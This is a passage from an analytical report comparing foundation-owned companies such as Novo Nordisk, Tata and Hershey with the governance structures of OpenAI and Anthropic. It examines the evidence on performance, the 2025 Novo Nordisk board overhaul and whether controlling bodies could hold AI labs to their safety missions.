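The evidence on pay is inconsistent. Thomsen reports that Danish foundation-owned companies pay their staff well and dismiss them less often. Draheim and Franke found no clear difference in either in Germany. Schröder and Thomsen found lower labour costs per employee in their international sample and suggest that people accept less pay from an employer whose values they share, though staff might conclude that the company has found a way to pay them less.

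Even a reliable ESG score would not measure a company's loyalty to its founder's purpose. Carlsberg can raise its score by cutting its breweries' emissions, which has little to do with its foundation's support for science. An AI lab could run its data centres on clean electricity, treat its staff well and publish a human rights policy, and still release models it had barely tested. Judging its loyalty would require comparing its decisions with its promises, which general ratings are not designed to do.

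### Companies missing from the data

Founders rarely set up a foundation to own a failing business, so foundation-owned companies may have been successful before their foundations owned them. Schröder and Thomsen argue that such an early advantage should have faded, since the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, but they found no lasting decline in profitability. They also found stronger results where foundations had owned companies for more than 45 years.

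That answer is only partly convincing, because long ownership can itself result from success. Schröder and Thomsen selected companies that had a foundation as owner in 2020 and traced their earlier results. This method would exclude a foundation whose company had collapsed before 2020, or one that had sold its company by then, as the Wellcome Trust did. The oldest foundations in such a sample are therefore those whose companies have lasted longest.

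Other companies are missing from the data because they publish too little. Block and colleagues identified 372 foundation-owned companies in Germany but could obtain accounts for only 136, since smaller companies do not have to publish an income statement. Their absence could matter a good deal, because the foundation-owned companies that did worse than their peers in Denmark were the small ones.

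Another problem is that the evidence relies heavily on Denmark. About a quarter of the foundation-owned observations in Schröder and Thomsen's profit study come from Denmark, more than from any other country. Only 4% come from Britain and the United States combined, although nearly half of the comparison group comes from the United States and Japan. Schröder and Thomsen got similar results when they also matched companies by country, but the study has too few American cases to show much about how a foundation would work in the United States.

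The model may depend on conditions found in Denmark, such as honest officials, high trust and a specialised supervisor. Italy shows what can happen without them. After a 1990 law, new charitable foundations received the shares of more than 80 savings banks. Local authorities directly or indirectly chose most of the guardians, and politicians came to dominate the boards. According to Thomsen, banks owned by these foundations had more bad loans and thinner capital reserves than other banks. His review also reports that Danish foundation-owned companies do no worse financially when guardians choose their own successors than when outsiders choose them. An outside appointer with political reasons to influence the company can therefore make a board worse.

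Much of the favourable research also comes from a small group in Copenhagen. Foundations that own companies, including the Carlsberg, Lundbeck and Interogo foundations, helped pay for Schröder and Thomsen's profit study, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation has supported Thomsen. This does not make the results wrong, and Thomsen warns that the model depends heavily on the quality of the guardians. But the German studies, mostly by other researchers, are less favourable.

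### Owners that seldom had to choose

The largest gap in the evidence is that these foundations have seldom had to choose between profit and purpose. Thomsen notes that most of them pay for charitable work with the company's dividends, as in the income-generating model, so higher profits usually serve their purpose. A guardian who cares deeply about that purpose would therefore make many of the same decisions as one who cares only about money.

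Higher ESG scores at foundation-owned companies would not by themselves show that the owners are willing to give up profit for social goals. If profits were no lower, the owners may never have had to give up much for those scores. Some improvements, such as using less energy or keeping experienced staff, can save as much money as they cost.

Charitable foundations' companies earned less than family foundations' companies in Germany and scored higher on ESG internationally. This may mean that charitable foundations accept lower profits in return for better conduct. But the two findings come from different samples, Block and colleagues attribute the lower profits to weak monitoring, and Schröder and Thomsen did not find lower profits.

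A better test would count how often guardians refused when a company could make a large profit by going against its purpose, but none of these studies does that. An AI lab's guardians could face this choice with every major release, when a delay might cost billions of dollars and let a rival move ahead. The good financial record of brewers and drug makers is weak evidence of what a lab's guardians would do.

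## Removing a company's leaders

A controlling body's greatest power is to replace the people who run its company. It usually has to do this through the board, so a foundation that wants a new chief executive must persuade the directors or replace them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation did both in 2025.

### The steps of a dismissal

The guardians first have to agree that the leaders should go. They then press the company's board to remove them, and if it resists, they call a shareholders' meeting, win the vote and put new people in charge. The table shows how this works in a Danish listed company.

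| Step | What the rules fix | What depends on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a view | The foundation's board decides by vote | Whether the guardians notice a problem and agree about it |
| Pressing the company's board | Nothing | Whether the directors give way |
| Calling a meeting | Owners of 5% of the capital can demand one, and the board must then call it within two weeks | Whether the board calls it without a formal demand |
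| Voting | A simple majority elects directors, and shareholders can remove those they elected at any time | Nothing, if the foundation has most of the votes |
| Installing successors | The new board can dismiss the chief executive | Whether good candidates accept and the staff stay |

Novo Nordisk gives shareholders three to five weeks' notice of a general meeting. A cooperative board could hold a vote on removing the company's leaders after three weeks, while a hostile board could delay it to about seven weeks.

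The foundation can't remove every director. In larger Danish companies, employees have a right to elect some of the directors, and only employees can replace them. Before the dispute, four of Novo Nordisk's twelve directors were elected by employees.

### The chief executive leaves

Novo Nordisk launched its weight-loss drug Wegovy in 2021 and became Europe's most valuable company. It then could not make enough of the drug, and American pharmacies sold cheap copies while a US rival, Eli Lilly, took much of the market. Its share price began to fall in mid-2024.

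In the spring of 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's leaders approached Novo Nordisk's leaders to seek more seats on the company's board and a discussion about replacing its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, sooner than planned, according to the foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. On 16 May the company announced that Jørgensen would step down by mutual agreement. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board as an observer and was to stand for election as a director in March 2026.

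The announcement by Novo Nordisk (2025) contained little criticism of Jørgensen. Sales, profits and the share price had almost tripled in his eight years, and the company's chair, Helge Lund, said the board was confident in its current plans. The company attributed the change to its recent difficulties in the market, the falling share price and the foundation's wish. It also noted that the foundation controlled most of the votes. BioSpace reported that Sørensen later told investors the two boards had at first disagreed about replacing Jørgensen.

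So the foundation got a new chief executive without a shareholder vote. Jørgensen stayed until August, when Mike Doustdar, who had spent much of his career at the company, took over. In September Doustdar announced 9,000 job cuts, about 11% of the workforce.

### The board follows

The agreement between the two boards did not last. Lund's board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep most of the existing ones, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Lund, his vice chair and five other independent directors would leave. Lund said the board had decided to call a meeting to elect new directors because of the foundation's position and its majority of the votes.

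Sørensen said the board had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing and had let the company expand too far as growth slowed. "This is a huge failure," he told reporters (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). The foundation also wanted directors who knew how to sell directly to consumers, since many Americans were paying for weight-loss drugs themselves. It did not object to Doustdar or his strategy.

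In October Lund described a dispute about who should sit on the board. At the shareholders' meeting in November he said the two sides had also failed to agree on "governance principles", as Gronholt-Pedersen reported. This suggests that he objected to how the foundation was using its power as well as to its candidates. The outgoing board defended its record by pointing out that sales had grown by 129% and operating profit by 137% since 2020, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026).

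In its press release, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) argued for renewing the board as soon as possible instead of waiting for the annual meeting in March. Yet Sørensen told investors that the early meeting was "not of our wish" and that the foundation would have liked longer to prepare. Both statements could be true if the foundation wanted a quick change but had expected the old directors to stay while it found replacements.

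The meeting on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and two other directors. A fifth candidate, Mikael Dolsten, who had led research at Pfizer, had withdrawn the day before for personal reasons, according to Novo Nordisk's *Candidate for the Board of Directors will not seek election* (2025).

His withdrawal left the board with five directors elected by shareholders and four elected by employees. One of the five could have joined all four employee directors to outvote the rest. That was unlikely at Novo Nordisk, but at an AI lab whose staff were loyal to the chief executive, such a majority could prevent a newly elected board from dismissing him.

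### What the other shareholders could do

Many investors disliked the change, above all that Sørensen would hold two posts at once. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). It abstained on all five proposals, and the California State Teachers' Retirement System planned to vote against the changes, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025).

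These votes could not affect the result. The Norwegian fund owned 1.79% of the capital but had only about 0.6% of the votes. Even if every other shareholder had voted against Sørensen, he would have won by 77% to 23%. Evan Seigerman, an analyst at the bank BMO, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that this amounted to "carte blanche to do whatever they want".

Some shareholders nevertheless thought the old board deserved to go. Claus Henrik Johansen, who runs a Danish healthcare fund, said nobody could give it a good review after its mistakes in the United States. Markus Manns of Union Investment, a German fund manager, considered the governance a problem but expected shareholders to tolerate it for a while. Others saw the case for new directors but questioned the choice of chair. Lukas Leu, a portfolio manager at another shareholder, asked why the chair had to be the old chief executive, BNN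 Bloomberg reported.

The Danish Shareholders' Association, which represents small investors, wanted an independent chair within 18 months. Its head, Mikael Bak, argued that foundation ownership works only if the foundation keeps its distance from the company and an independent board supports the chief executive.

### A temporary exception

The foundation's own principles supported Bak's position. They call for each company in the group to have an independent board and an independent chair, to keep the foundation at arm's length and maintain a balance of power. In its *FAQ*, the foundation calls Sørensen's appointment a "temporary exception", justified by the company's need for a chair who knew both it and the drug industry well. Sørensen intends to serve for two or three years and has said that finding his successor is one of his two main tasks. He told investors that this arrangement was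 "not at all" the governance the foundation wanted for the future.

The first exception led to a second. The foundation's principles also call for its leadership to overlap with that of its holding company, Novo Holdings. Sørensen had chaired both, but he gave up the Novo Holdings post to avoid being chair at all three levels. The foundation now relies on two other guardians to connect it with Novo Holdings.

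The new board also fell short of the company's goal that at least half of the directors elected by shareholders be independent. According to Novo Nordisk, only two of the five were independent after Dolsten withdrew. The company planned to restore an independent majority at the annual meeting in March 2026. One of the two, de Jong, also chairs Novonesis, the other large company the foundation controls. The foundation maintains that he meets the Danish definition of independence.

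Sørensen was the only one of the five directors elected by shareholders who also sat on the foundation's board, and Hansmann and Thomsen found the highest returns at companies with about that much overlap. But their study didn't distinguish chairs from ordinary members. An ordinary shared director can inform the guardians and then leave while they judge the company. Sørensen chairs both the board that oversees Doustdar and the foundation board that must judge that oversight.

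The other guardians can replace Sørensen. The foundation's board has ten members, three of them elected by employees, and it chooses its chair each year by a simple majority. Any member can propose someone else. Sørensen also chairs the committee that nominates new guardians, but he must leave the room when that committee or the full board discusses his positions. The other guardians might still keep him, because they would be dismissing the chair they had sent to rescue the company.

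They would also face little outside pressure to do it. A promise to leave after two or three years is not binding, and the minority shareholders cannot enforce it. A founder who wanted such an exception to end could write an expiry date into the foundation's charter, so that keeping the same person in both posts after that date would require the supervisor's approval.

### One year later

Shareholders re-elected Sørensen as chair in March 2026. By November the company's prospects had improved, largely because its Wegovy pill was selling well. Novo Nordisk had warned that adjusted sales and operating profit, which exclude certain unusual items, might fall by as much as 6% in 2026. It now expected between a 2% fall and a 2% rise, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). Adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was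 34% higher than a year earlier.

The unadjusted figures were weaker. Third-quarter net profit fell by 16%, according to dpa-AFX's *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026), although Europa Press' *Novo gana un 14% más hasta septiembre y eleva previsiones anuales* (2026) reported a 14% rise for the first nine months.

The new board probably deserves little credit for this, because the old board had appointed Doustdar and approved his job cuts, and the company had been developing the pill for years. But the results do show that a drug company can keep working through an upheaval of this size. Jeppesen and Vestergaard (2026), in *Otte udskiftninger på to år*, counted eight members of the executive management who had left or announced their departure since spring 2025. The latest was the finance director, Karsten Munk Knudsen, who was leaving after 27 years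 with the group.

### Criticism from the Carlsberg Foundation

Leaders of Danish foundations rarely criticise one another in public, but Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, did so in June 2026 in an interview with the business newspaper *Børsen*. Asked about Sørensen's move, she said that she would never do it herself and that the affair had confirmed her view that the Carlsberg Foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*).

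Schultz wants guardians to understand the company's market and have advisers ready before a crisis, and she says the company needs to know about any "red lines" the foundation has. She may not have been entirely detached, because Henrik Poulsen, the vice chair who left Novo Nordisk's board, also chaired the board of the Carlsberg brewery. But her objection does not depend on who was right about the American market. In the same article, Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned that the affair could make international investors think worse of listed companies owned by Danish foundations.

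If an AI lab's guardians agreed on red lines in advance and told the managers, for example, that they would not accept a release without outside testing, they would not have to settle the principle during a dispute. They would still need the power to replace a board that crossed a red line, and people ready to take over. Sørensen could take over quickly because he had run the company for 16 years.

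### Tata Sons

Tata, India's largest business group, had a similar upheaval nine years earlier. Charitable trusts own about 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company that controls the software company TCS and has large stakes in Tata Steel, Tata Motors and many other businesses. The trusts could also nominate a third of Tata Sons' directors, who had a veto over important decisions.

Cyrus Mistry succeeded Ratan Tata as chairman of Tata Sons in December 2012, while Tata continued to chair the main trusts. Mistry's family owned 18.4% of Tata Sons, which made it the largest shareholder after the trusts. On 24 October 2016 the board voted to replace Mistry, without announcing the item in advance, and brought Ratan Tata back as interim chairman the same day.

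Tata Sons later accused Mistry of producing weak results outside TCS and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and of weakening the holding company's control over its businesses. Mistry replied that Ratan Tata and another trustee had interfered so much that he could not do his job.

After the vote, he still chaired several companies lower down the group, and the independent directors of Indian Hotels and Tata Chemicals publicly supported him. Tata Sons called shareholders' meetings to remove him, although it owned less than half of some of these companies and so could not be sure of winning. On 19 December, eight weeks after his dismissal, he resigned from the remaining boards at these companies, before most of the meetings took place. In February 2017, the shareholders of Tata Sons removed him as a director there too. Later that month, Natarajan Chandrasekaran, who had run TCS, became the permanent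 chairman.

Mistry's family companies went to court, arguing that the majority had oppressed the minority shareholders. A company law tribunal rejected the case in July 2018. In December 2019 an appeal tribunal reversed that decision and ordered Tata Sons to reinstate Mistry, although his term would have ended in March 2017. The Supreme Court suspended the order within weeks and overturned it in March 2021. It held that dismissing a chairman does not by itself oppress the shareholders who supported him. The case lasted more than four years, and Mistry never returned to his post.

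In 2022 Tata Sons addressed the problem that Novo Nordisk's critics raised by changing its articles so that the same person cannot chair both the company and the main trusts. Ratan Tata had held both positions for years before Mistry succeeded him, and he held them again for four months after Mistry's dismissal.

The trusts' votes are useful only if the trustees agree on how to use them. After Ratan Tata died in October 2024, his half-brother Noel Tata became chair of the trusts, and the trustees soon split into two camps. In September 2025 four of them refused to keep Vijay Singh, a fellow trustee, as one of the trusts' representatives on the Tata Sons board. The next month the other camp declined to renew the term of one of the four, Mehli Mistry, a cousin of Cyrus who had sided with Ratan Tata in 2016. The quarrel worried the Indian government enough that two senior ministers met the leaders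 of the trusts and the company. Trustees fighting over their own seats would find it hard to act together against a chief executive, who might play one camp off against the other.

### Why the dismissals held

At both companies, the controlling body had enough votes that its opponents could not change who led the company. Novo Nordisk's minority shareholders could only protest, and the Mistry family could only sue while someone else ran the company. A foundation with 45% of the votes would have had to win over other investors first, and the leaders it wanted to remove could have lobbied the same investors.

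Each controlling body also had a replacement available and sent its own chair, who had previously run the company, to take over. This was quick and reassured people who remembered his earlier success, but it made the owner less independent of the company just when it had most reason to want an outside view. A young AI lab might have no trusted former leader, so its guardians would need to identify candidates in advance.

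No large group of employees at Novo Nordisk or Tata threatened to leave with the dismissed leaders, whereas almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Novo Nordisk was trying to shrink its workforce. Its patents and factories, and Tata's steelworks and hotels, would have stayed with the companies no matter who left.

Both disputes were about business performance or control, and neither controlling body had to show that the leaders had betrayed a public mission. Many investors, including some who disliked the foundation's methods, already believed something was wrong at Novo Nordisk because its share price had been falling. Guardians might have to dismiss the head of an AI lab for neglecting safety while sales were soaring, when most investors and staff would oppose the dismissal.

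## OpenAI and Anthropic compared with foundation-owned companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a controlling body that could, on paper, replace most of the company's board, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did at Novo Nordisk in 2025. These bodies are the OpenAI Foundation, which is a charity, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

| | Novo Nordisk | Hershey | OpenAI | Anthropic |
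|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling body's share of the capital | 28.1% | About 28% | 26% | None |
| Power over the company's board | 77.3% of the votes | About 80% of the votes | Appoints and removes every director | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| Purpose | Keep control of the company and fund research | Fund a free school | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit |
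| Who chooses the guardians | Existing guardians, except for three whom employees elect | Existing trustees, after notifying the attorney general | Existing directors of the foundation | Existing trustees, after notifying a committee of the company's board |
| Guardians on the company's board | One, who chairs it | Up to three | Many | None |
| Public supervisor | Danish Business Authority | Pennsylvania's attorney general | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None with a clear duty to protect the trust |
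| How control could end | A charter change, if the regulator approves | A sale, which the attorney general could challenge | A restructuring, which the attorneys general could oppose | A vote by a large majority of shareholders |

Of the owners compared here, the OpenAI Foundation has the most complete power over its company's board. At Novo Nordisk, employees elect some of the directors. Yet in 2024 the OpenAI nonprofit was planning to give up that control.

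### How outsiders kept OpenAI under nonprofit control

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, they thought at first that this was the best way to develop AI safely without pressure to make a profit. In 2019, to raise more money, the charity created a for-profit subsidiary and kept control of it. The subsidiary capped what investors and staff could earn, and anything above the cap was to go to the charity. For example, if an investor put in $1 billion under a cap of 20 times that amount and the stake grew to $50 billion, the investor would get $20 billion and the charity $30 billion.

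In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and release it from the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have exchanged its control and other assets for shares, and used them to fund separate charitable projects. It would have resembled the Ford Foundation of the 1950s, a very rich charity with no say in the company its wealth came from. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment.

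The opposition came from outside, in a public letter called *Not For Private Gain*. The letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, arguing that the plan was illegal and would remove the safeguards that they and the nonprofit provided. In May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Fried and Reiter attribute the outcome to OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit regulated by two states, which made it difficult for OpenAI to curb its guardians' power when it tried.

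The two attorneys general and the people who lobbied them therefore deserve most of the credit for stopping the plan. OpenAI's board was ready to give up control, as Hershey's trustees were in 2002, and in both cases state officials intervened to prevent it.

The history of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, suggests how much the charity's legal status mattered. In 2023 xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. It dropped that status in May 2024, and the public did not learn of the change for about a year, the Future of Life Institute reports. No charity controlled xAI, so no attorney general had charitable assets to protect.

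The attorneys general did not preserve the nonprofit's claim to everything above the cap. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, it replaced the capped shares with ordinary ones, so the investor in the example above would now keep the whole $50 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and a right to more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation.

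OpenAI's redirection took place in several steps, and outsiders stopped only one. That step was the easiest to see and challenge because the nonprofit would have had to give up control in a single transaction. The settlement may not be permanent. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

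### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

Bracy and Aguilar (2026) write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the special Class N stock through which the OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's directors also gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The company's articles of incorporation do not define that phrase. The foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and keep these powers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could not do the same, because its votes come with its shares.

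OpenAI also signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, setting the conditions under which he would not oppose the restructuring. Under the memorandum, the foundation keeps the right to appoint and remove every director of the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Hershey's trustees, by comparison, can influence a product only through the company's board.

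The committee becomes involved at the end of a process that the company's managers run. An internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To block a release, the committee would have to overrule that decision, probably just before a launch that customers and investors were expecting.

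Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they may have approved the plans that the committee would be stopping. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This is a sensible balance between knowledge and independence, since he can hear what the managers propose without becoming responsible for it. But he is only one of several people overseeing safety, and most safety decisions will still depend on colleagues who serve on both boards.

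The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

The OpenAI Foundation has given away little so far. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 of its holdings. If it were a private foundation, the 5% payout rule would require it to distribute more than $8 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation received its present stake only in late October 2025 and cannot easily turn it into cash. But the Danish foundations that distributed nothing in 1982 also had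 reasons for waiting, and the OpenAI Foundation, as a public charity, has no payout rule to meet.

### The arguments over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI argues that building AI costs so much that a lab must raise tens of billions of dollars to stay at the frontier, and that a charity controlling a failing lab has little influence over how the technology develops. It also argues that its mission and commercial success advance together under the new structure. The company must by law consider its mission and everyone it affects, the foundation stays in control, and every rise in the company's value gives the foundation more to spend on curing diseases.

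This is a reasonable defence of raising money, but it does not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control, as OpenAI proposed in 2024. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 suggests that it did not have to. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the shares it sold, although ordinary buyers have no realistic chance of choosing any director. They bought at $83 a share, and the price closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Investors were then willing to pay for shares in a leading lab without getting control of it, though they may insist on more when they are less enthusiastic about AI.

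Critics of OpenAI disagree about what is wrong with it. Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's planned listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company discloses its governance risks, including the foundation's legal duty to put its mission ahead of the share price. Bracy reports that California's attorney general has confirmed a continuing investigation into OpenAI.

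Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that the structure has much effect. The paper compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money because they need so much capital. Three companies are too few to show that legal form makes no difference, particularly as the strongest powers at OpenAI are about a year old. Still, the argument is a good reason to look for evidence that the foundation will use its powers, rather than assume it will because it has them.

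Aprill takes a position between the two. She considers the 2025 settlement better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit making grants with little control over the business. But she points out that OpenAI has to publish so little that outsiders cannot tell how well it is governed.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divides power between two bodies, each with a special share that carries no claim on profits. The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trust as an independent body meant to help the company balance its goals. The trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven.

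The second body is a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders. It holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. Everyone who owns ordinary Class A shares has the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, own shares that normally have no votes. (Anthropic calls these Class N too, although they are the opposite of OpenAI's Class N.)

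The founders' 50.1% does not depend on how many other shares they own, so they can give away their wealth without losing voting power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their equity. After the gifts, they would together own about 2% of Anthropic and still decide most shareholder votes. The Ford family has a similar advantage at Ford.

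Unlike the Fords' stock, the founders' share cannot serve their descendants for long. It lapses once the number of founders in the holding company, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which makes it harder for a new shareholder to take over the board quickly. While the share is in force, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders.

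Anthropic has also separated charity from control, much as Bosch and Patagonia did. It put non-voting shares, about 5% of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund, which can donate to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Because the fund holds them, the trust that elects the directors has no endowment to protect.

The trust's power is narrower than the table suggests. Under the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), though Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it can block important decisions. Anthropic's charter before the listing gave the trust a weaker right, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by loops on the forum LessWrong. The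 trust was entitled to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but would have to act through its directors if it objected.

It has not always had enough directors to do so. One of the trust's four nominees resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. He could not have used that vote where he had a conflict of interest, such as on his own dismissal, but a three-to-three tie would have left him in office anyway. The trust still had the power to appoint another director, its most important power, but had failed to use it for about five months.

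Even with all four of its seats full, the trust would lose its majority if one of those directors sided with the founders' three. According to Zinner, one of the four appointments needs further approval, so the trust can be sure of choosing only three directors by itself.

The trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and choose their own successors. Before choosing one, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. This requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but Hershey's trustees must notify a public official rather than one of the people they oversee. Anthropic's founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

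The trust has five seats, one of them vacant. Its members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers this group suited to good governance but not specifically to AI safety. Their expertise may be enough for choosing directors. To judge whether those directors were properly supervising the release of a dangerous model, the trustees would need technical advisers independent of the managers. Frazier also found nothing in the prospectus requiring managers to leave the decision on such a release to the board.

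### Who can end the trust's powers

When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a "failsafe" let a large majority of stockholders change the arrangement, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter called this a "kill switch" for investors and noted in May 2026 that its full details were not public. loops found no such clause in the pre-listing charter, which allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary share only if the trust agreed. The clause therefore had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

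The October prospectus changed who could use such a clause. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on certain matters. If a vote to end the trust also counts the general shareholder vote in the usual way, outside investors cannot win it alone, whatever majority is required, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote.

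The clause would then no longer mainly protect investors. Two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president, and the trust's directors are supposed to be able to dismiss both. Neither could abolish the trust alone, and employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might refuse to help. But the trust would be weakest if the founders were united in a dispute and the staff agreed with them.

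If the founders and staff voted to end the trust, an attorney general might not defend the trustees. The trust is a private purpose trust, not a charity, so the law that kept OpenAI under its nonprofit may not apply. Without the trust, little would hold Anthropic's directors to the mission except the weak duty that binds every public benefit corporation.

Fried and Reiter observe that OpenAI inherited guardians with this much power over investors from its years as a charity, rather than choosing them deliberately, and cannot easily remove them. Anthropic designed its trust deliberately and included a way to undo it. In terms of permanence, OpenAI's arrangement is closer to a Danish foundation.

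### Whether Hershey and Novo Nordisk are good precedents

Fried and Reiter argue that the older companies offer little guidance to AI labs. Bosch and Patagonia have mission-driven owners but no outside investors who could object. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but a foundation that funds a school or medical research wants dividends and a valuable company, just as those investors do. OpenAI's guardians may have to forgo profit for safety, and the investors will bear most of the cost. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians with power over investors had a mission that conflicted sharply with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

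The claim that severe conflict is impossible at Hershey and Novo Nordisk goes slightly too far. Hershey's trustees disappointed the other shareholders when they abandoned the sale in 2002, and many investors disliked the way Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the board. But both disputes were about who should own or run the company. Hershey's trustees never asked it to sell less chocolate for the good of its customers, and Novo Nordisk's foundation wanted new directors because it thought the company should be selling more.

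Among the older cases, Cafédirect resembles the labs more closely in having both outside shareholders and a mission that costs money, but its guardians have only one board seat and a narrow veto. The precedents therefore show fairly well how a controlling body can keep its votes and replace a board, but they give almost no evidence that guardians would use those powers to make a company earn less.

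If Eldar and Ørberg are right that the 2025 restructuring moved OpenAI towards the income-generating model, its foundation is becoming more like Novo Nordisk's, and the older cases are becoming better precedents. That would reassure investors but worry anyone relying on the foundation to hold back a dangerous product.

The foundation's legal powers support Fried and Reiter's view, since a charity that only wanted income would not need a committee able to halt releases. But the foundation's finances support Eldar and Ørberg's. If delaying a release reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion in equity, more than half of what it has promised to spend on health and resilience. Even guardians who weren't greedy might let the release go ahead, because they could sincerely believe that the money would save more lives than the delay. The foundation would also receive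 extra shares if OpenAI's valuation rose far enough, which adds to the temptation.

Anthropic's trust would lose nothing from a similar delay, because its share has no economic value. Its design is better on this point, although it has less power over the board and weaker protection against abolition.

The OpenAI Foundation could reduce its conflict by gradually selling its shares and spending the proceeds, since its Class N stock would keep it in control. Bracy presents this as a risk to investors, who could end up with a controlling owner that has no money in the company. It would be an improvement for the mission, because the foundation would then have control without much money at stake, like Patagonia's purpose trust. Guardians who also sat on OpenAI's board would no longer have to protect the charity's fortune as a reason to favour a release, though they would still have other reasons.

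## Pressure from investors, staff and rivals

A company depends on its investors, computing suppliers and staff, and a controlling body's votes do not oblige any of them to keep supporting it. If enough of them threaten to withdraw, a board that nobody can outvote may still have to give way, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did within five days in November 2023.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

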